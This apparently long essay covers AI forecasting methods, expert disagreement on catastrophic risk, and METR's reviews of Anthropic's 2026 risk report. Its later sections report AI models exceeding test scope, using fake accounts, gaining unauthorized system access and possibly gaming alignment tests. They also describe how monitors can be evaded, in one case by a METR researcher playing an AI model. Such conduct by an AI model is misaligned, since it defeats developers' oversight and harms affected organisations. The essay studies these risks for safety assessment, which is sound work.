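P(AGI) = P(AGI | M) × P(M) + P(AGI | no M) × P(no M)

Suppose Ben puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20 percent and the chance that AI masters eight-hour software tasks by the end of 2028 at 40 percent. If reaching that milestone would raise his AGI forecast to 35 percent, missing it must lower the forecast to 10 percent, because 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.20. Someone whose forecast would stay at 20 percent either way is treating the milestone as unrelated to AGI.

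Milestones can also reveal possible inconsistencies in a forecast before its deadline. When the institute's survey began, the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but not eight hours until 2030. This implies a doubling about every seven months through 2026, then more than two years for each doubling. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their two answers.

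A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Ana gives the eight-hour milestone 70 percent, Ben gives it 30 percent, and the milestone is reached, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.49. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent gets the best expected score by saying 70 percent, not by exaggerating. To forecast a date, people can give a probability for each of several deadlines and score each one.

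A single success would favor Ana's view over Ben's by only 7 to 3. Five independent successes, each favoring her view by that much, would together favor it by about 69 to 1. Milestones in AI are rarely independent, so it would take more than five to reach that ratio.

### How earlier forecasts fared

The researchers who answered the 2023 survey were much too cautious about mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems, came three years after the survey. How badly the forecast did depends on the probability respondents gave to a solution by 2026, which the median date alone doesn't show.

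Well-known public predictions have more often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by September 4, 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site covers "the loudest public predictions", so its results don't fairly measure forecasters in general. Some of its verdicts also depend on wording. For example, the prediction about code looks better for leading AI companies, where AI now writes much of the code, than for programmers everywhere.

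These few cases suggest that forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and overestimated how soon it would change ordinary workplaces. If that pattern continues, AI will meet definitions based on proofs and test scores long before it meets those that require it to do every job.

On May 8, while the institute's survey was still open, METR published an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026, and it was within half an hour of what the experts and superforecasters expected by then.

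## Whether experts who disagree about catastrophic risk disagree about facts

Well-known researchers give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the neural network pioneers Yann LeCun at 0 percent and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is also at about 50 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about AI risk, are at almost 100 percent. Some of this difference is probably about what words mean. People call the probability P(doom), but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom). Researchers can avoid the word, as Chalmers would suggest, by describing one catastrophe to everyone and seeing whether they still disagree.

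### Twenty-two people and one definition

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration". The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Many of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

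Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Nobody could verify the million-year condition, but the definition does exclude less severe outcomes. If AI systems took control of every government but left billions of people alive and prosperous, that would not count, though many people would call it disempowerment.

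From start to end, the median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent in the concerned group. The final ranges did not overlap, since the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2 percent and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

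Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Changing the description of the harm made far more difference to the gap than eight weeks of discussion did.

| Question | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
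| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's median is about 170 times the skeptics' in the first row, but only a third higher in the fourth. Many skeptics expect serious trouble from AI, but later and with more survivors than the concerned group expects.

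The two groups also agree that AI will probably reach a level this century that many people would call AGI. They disagree about what happens next. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave that last outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group. These disagreements are about facts, but most of them concern events decades away.

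### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main question. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would have answers by 2030, so they asked participants how likely various events were and how each would affect their estimates of catastrophic risk.

The best crux for bringing the groups' views closer together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of a skeptic, under the alias Blake, and a concerned participant, under the alias Yael.

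| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the event is, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then

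0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The answer should therefore narrow their disagreement by about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 percent. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.

Finding the dangerous abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. The gap narrows in the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael worries less. As with Ben's milestone, each person's conditional estimates average out to their current one, so Blake and Yael can expect the result to bring their percentages closer only because they disagree about how likely the finding is.

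The two groups also disagreed widely about facts that had little bearing on their estimates of risk. The median concerned participant gave an 80 percent chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10 percent. Learning the answer would not change the median estimate of catastrophe in either group.

Participants also disagreed about what some facts would mean. Ten of the 22 said catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a year before 2071, eight said it would be less likely, and four saw no net effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

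The question that would move skeptics most was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 percent or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own estimates had halved. That result would not move the median skeptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants assumed people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only if good evidence had appeared, and so were not simply deferring to their peers.

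### Background expectations

The search for cruxes explained only a small part of the disagreement. Some of the rest comes from what participants expected before considering any particular fact about AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans drove many large animals to extinction, and expected something similar when a more capable kind of agent appears. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did.

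A participant with the alias Teshi described the two styles of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose that five things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and each independently has an even chance. The probability of extinction is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

Suppose five independent events each have an even chance of going well. If humanity survives only when all five go well, the probability of extinction is about 97 percent, but if it goes extinct only when all five go badly, the probability is about 3 percent. Two people could agree on the odds of each event and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which outcome requires all five.

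Background expectations can be partly tested against evidence. Historians could collect old predictions that relied on several steps of theory and check how often they came true, though some of the same disagreement would return when they chose which predictions resemble those about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust arguments of this kind forecast more or less accurately.

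The organizers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, so the results don't show how common either view is. Participants also spent no more than about ten minutes on most of the crux questions. After about ten minutes on one of them, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe following two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first, was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a very similar version, it was 17 percent. Many of the effects the study was trying to measure are smaller than that change.

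### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some AI experts are skeptical of catastrophic risk because they don't know the safety literature. Field surveyed 111 people with training, work experience or publications in machine learning, and found two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together. The "controllable tool" cluster included the beliefs that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks were overstated, and that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster included the belief that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. These clusters don't show that experts fall into two separate groups, because people spread evenly between the two views would produce similar correlations.

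Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't match its results.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

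The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts to test whether reading changed their opinions, and found no clear effect. The skeptics in the 2023 study are better evidence against the explanation, because their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points even though they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject.

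The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent responded. Those who responded may have been more interested in AI safety than those who did not. Only 87 reached the last third of the survey. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

Some of the disagreement Field found may still be about what words mean. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but the statements that formed the clusters were mostly about "future AIs", "advanced AI" or "our AIs". Someone picturing today's chatbots could agree that people can always turn them off, while someone picturing a superhuman scientist could disagree. One respondent complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about large language models.

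### What two rival camps agreed on

"AI as Normal Technology" and *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress, come from two camps that also looked for cruxes. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop trying to find strong disagreements about the near future, and failed. In a joint article that November, Kapoor et al. defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper.

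With that definition in place, they agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that even in 2029, AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris. Both camps said nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that AIs should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They supported independent audits and whistleblower protections, and thought rapid, secret improvements in AI would be dangerous.

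They still disagreed about what would limit progress. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a company to develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would require feedback from real-world use, which takes time, and they expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* argues that companies will more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. It also argues that alignment will become essential because other controls will fail as AI becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor put more faith in those controls.

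These disagreements are mostly factual. The comparison between an AI and several new hires over a year, for example, would show how much experience an AI needs to learn a job. But Narayanan and Kapoor also treat strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. If a company built a system that seemed to be strong AGI in the laboratory, the two camps could again argue about what "AGI" means.

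### Predictions that events have tested

One crux in the 2023 study was whether AI would solve either the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median concerned participant 10 percent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result appears to have met this condition. Yet both groups had said that a success would hardly affect their estimates of catastrophic risk. The concerned group's median was 20 percent if it happened and 24 percent if it didn't, while the skeptics' median was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't.

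AI's progress in mathematics has also surprised people in both camps that wrote the joint article. Kapoor et al. expected that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently. Whether the 2026 proofs contradict this depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human direction "independently" allows. The proofs do suggest that both camps were too cautious, so they do little to show which camp is right.

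Earlier forecasts separate the groups a little better. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts predicted 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later review found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that occurred. These misses weaken the case for expecting slow AI progress, but they don't show that AI would try to kill anyone or would succeed if it tried.

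People may also disagree about whether a forecasted event has happened. For another crux, participants estimated the chance that a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, and qualifying behavior included autonomous hacking. OpenAI suspended some training after one of its models breached Hugging Face, but a temporary suspension is not clearly an attempt to disable the model. Skeptics had put the chance of such an attempt at 5 percent and the concerned group at 30 percent, so both sides have a reason to care whether a judge would count the suspension.

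According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Halperin spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6, which suggests that it didn't meet that standard, though one anecdote can't settle the matter. Narayanan still defended his framework in July 2026. By the time of the joint article, *AI 2027* had moved its median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, which brought it slightly closer to its critics.

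People are not very good at predicting what will change their minds. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because of increased attention from policymakers. The institute could learn more by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones.

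### How much risk is acceptable

Even people who agreed on every probability could disagree about what to do. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates moral premises from definitional, factual and causal ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes the probability of catastrophe from how much a planner should pay to eliminate it. That amount depends partly on the weight the planner gives to future generations and to the benefits of AI.

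Many of the skeptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die than to a 25 percent chance. With a world population of eight billion, a 0.12 percent chance of extinction amounts to almost ten million expected deaths.

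Among Field's respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still be large enough to warrant concern.

Surveys could separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about acceptable risk by asking each expert for the probability of catastrophe and the highest probability at which they would still build the system. A skeptic might answer 0.2 percent and 0.1 percent, and a concerned expert 20 percent and 5 percent. Their estimates of the danger would differ by a factor of 100, but both would oppose building the system because each estimate exceeds that expert's own limit.

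## Whether outsiders can check a developer's claim that risk is low

Someone who has decided how much risk is acceptable still needs to know how much risk a system poses, and most of the evidence is inside the company that built it. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models and rated the risk from misalignment as low. The rating covers specific models as of July 15, so checking it doesn't require a definition of AGI. METR has reviewed two parts of the report. It agreed with both ratings but did not accept all of Anthropic's reasons, and it thinks Anthropic may already have crossed a threshold that the company said it had not reached.

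### How people build and attack safety cases

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this ferry route is safe", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The ferry company might claim that the hull rarely fails and that the lifeboats work if it does. Critics can then say which part they reject. They might find that the inspector looked at a different ship, that the crew practiced only in calm water, or that nobody considered a fire.

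Critics can also show that two of the claims are likely to fail together. If the hull has a 1 percent chance of failing, and the lifeboats have a 5 percent chance of failing when passengers need them, the risk seems to be

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

But if hulls fail mainly in storms, and crews can't launch the lifeboats in half of those storms, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. That is ten times higher, even though the company may have measured both failure rates quite accurately.

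### What "misalignment" and "low" mean in the report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the structure of a safety case and begins with definitions. It defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" inside a model (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

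Nobody can apply this definition directly, because full understanding may require tools that don't yet exist for reading a model's internal workings, so Anthropic and its reviewers have to infer misalignment from what models write and do. The definition also differs from Google DeepMind's, in which a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If a developer wanted a model to do something plainly unethical and the model did it, the model would be misaligned by Anthropic's definition but not by Google DeepMind's.

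Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. Mowshowitz repeats an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI carelessly starts other AI agents that then go wrong. The first AI may have done a lot of harm without being misaligned. Mowshowitz thinks the report pays too little attention to such incidental harm, which he sees as most of what happened in the lead-up to the Hugging Face breach.

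The report counts both a model's direct damage and its contribution to a later catastrophe. It lists eight ways this could happen, which do not include mass unemployment but do include sabotaging safety research, leaving hidden flaws in code or training data that affect later models, running unmonitored copies of itself, and undermining government decisions.

In the report, "risk" means the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation, and it is rated in words such as "low". Such a rating doesn't show whether Anthropic has in mind a tiny chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a smaller one. A rating can also stay the same while the risk gradually changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026, Anthropic called the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher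 than for previous models", and it did not change the label to "low" until August.

### From capabilities to mitigation

The August report covers two models in detail, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. For each type of misalignment, it treats risk as a product:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of harm not mitigated

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears in a wide range of situations, so that tests should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

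| Type of misalignment | What Anthropic claims about the danger | What Anthropic claims about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of the table depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on, for example by planning something without revealing it in its written reasoning. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, but that is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. According to Mowshowitz, the report accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

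Anthropic's argument about mitigation is that a model trying to cause most of these harms from inside the company would have to try repeatedly, and that many attempts would be visible to monitors, which would probably catch at least one. If a model makes 30 attempts and the monitors have an independent 10 percent chance of catching each, they will catch at least one about 96 percent of the time. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that the model can avoid the monitors altogether, the overall chance of catching it falls to 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86 percent, and no number of further attempts could raise it above 90 percent. One hidden ability would make both the tests and the monitors fail.

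Anthropic also makes two claims about completeness, that its eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Mowshowitz accepts most of the report's conclusions about current models but rejects the claim about the pathways. Preparing for eight listed dangers shows little about how a developer would cope with a ninth. Mowshowitz would find the list more convincing if Anthropic had prepared its defenses without those eight dangers in mind.

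Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from naturally arising misalignment along the eight pathways is very low, but the company raised its rating to low because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz points out that the total risk could not have been very low, since Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as low. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, which raised a concern that training may have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. That concern is useful, but Claude's approval of the rest of the report is weak evidence if the question is whether models like Claude can hide things.

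### What METR concluded in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They believed this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

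That last criticism is the most serious. If Anthropic would probably have written "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, the rating is weak evidence of either. METR's agreement adds separate support, but its reason is based on the models' limited capabilities and so gets weaker as models improve. Jurkovic's two positions are therefore consistent. He agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, and his November letter, in which he wrote that humanity faced a coin toss by 2030, is about the models that companies will build over the next four years.

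Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and none affected the review's conclusions.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led the reviewers to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had reason to be more confident than METR was, without any way of knowing that.

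An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to interpret a model's behavior even when the transcripts are available. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI published its account on August 4, but Anthropic had not analyzed the transcripts when it published the risk report ten days later. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI later agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have noticed that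 they were being tested. These explanations have very different implications for a risk report, and the disagreement does not depend on how misalignment is defined.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It worries that AI which speeds up its own development could shift power between or within countries, or escape human control. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which METR calls an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when

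- it observes or expects overall AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and
- the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The July version replaced a simpler statement with more specific wording, which Mowshowitz finds harder to parse but acceptable. The test in Anthropic's February report was whether a model could automate research and development in any field. METR objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. The new threshold addresses this objection by measuring the speedup.

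In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

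On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On the same day, METR published a longer study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures, most of which come from an index that combines many benchmark scores.

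| Source of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An index that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
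| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The dispute is partly about measurement, because it is unclear from the data whether the speedup is above or below 2. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is lopsided, and the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 35 to 55 percent, depending on the curve fitted to the interval. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

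Unreleased models make measurement even harder for outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Anthropic's measures also differ on how far Model 2 is ahead of Mythos 5. It is only about a month of progress ahead on the capability index, but it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

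The wording matters too, because a policy that required AI to double progress by itself would set a higher bar than one that required progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra's paraphrase fits the second reading better. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast.

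The baseline is also open to interpretation. METR's comparison period runs until October 2025, by which time AI may already have been helping with research. An earlier period would avoid this problem and might show slower progress, which would make the recent speedup larger. But the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than the average, and that would make the speedup smaller.

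Finally, the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which AI tends to improve fastest. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this qualification and says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

Anthropic could remove most of these ambiguities by publishing a formula, with a named index and fixed dates for the baseline. The formula would not settle whether to treat the threshold as crossed when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have treated its threshold as crossed in August, since it called a factor above 2 plausible in a private report. Since then, Anthropic has said in its filing to go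 public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the study or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra also works out what a doubling implies. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, then methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

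0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If methods contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which research speed is the square root of the product of labor and experimental computing power, tripling the speed with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times faster improvement in methods, which takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises the labor estimate to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find as research continues.

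Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's calculation, but the match is weak evidence because METR's earlier research found that people answer such questions poorly. A loose model and an unreliable survey can also agree by coincidence. Still, if an outsider could show that staff were only twice as productive, then either at least one assumption in Cotra's calculation would be wrong or AI would not have doubled progress.

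### Four reviews with the same verdict

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, and agreed with the rating in all four cases in the table.

| Anthropic's assessment | Rating | METR's view | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Agreed | Unredacted drafts and further nonpublic evidence |
| February 2026, on automated research | Very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Nonpublic materials |
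| August 2026, on misalignment | Low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because of limited capabilities | The internal report only |
| August 2026, on automated research | Low | Agreed, but found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed | The private report and extensive internal data |

During the pilot review, METR (2025) asked follow-up questions and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Anthropic (2025) also gave METR all the text it had redacted from the public version of its report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

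In February 2026, Anthropic based its case for a very low risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Even if all 16 had said that a model couldn't do their work, up to 17 percent of all staff could have thought it could, at a 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

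METR's repeated agreement could mean that the risk was low every time, or that METR would have agreed anyway. In February and August, it agreed with Anthropic's ratings because of evidence or arguments other than those Anthropic had relied on most. This makes the second explanation less likely, because a reviewer that approved everything would not have needed different reasons. But METR has not yet reviewed an Anthropic model that it considered dangerous, so nobody knows how it would handle one or how Anthropic would respond.

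### Access, redactions and the veto

METR had much more access for the November study than for the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on training, benchmarks and staffing.

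Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since details of how to speed up AI research might help others do it. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and without most of the reasons for it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

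METR's terms reduce this problem in one respect, because readers at least know how much is missing. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A veto is worse than a redaction because readers may never learn that anything is missing. Suppose a company allows every favorable review to be published but blocks half of the unfavorable ones. If reviewers are equally likely to reach either view, two thirds of the published reviews will be favorable. Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear in October, which suggests it was not using its veto this way. If the company had to announce every review it commissions, outsiders could count the ones that never appeared.

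Outsiders given access have also found problems that documents alone would not have revealed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model, to test how well the company monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

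Preparing for outside review can help a developer find problems that its own checks missed. After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across only while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

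### Whether METR is independent

In September 2026, Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison for four reasons in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026).

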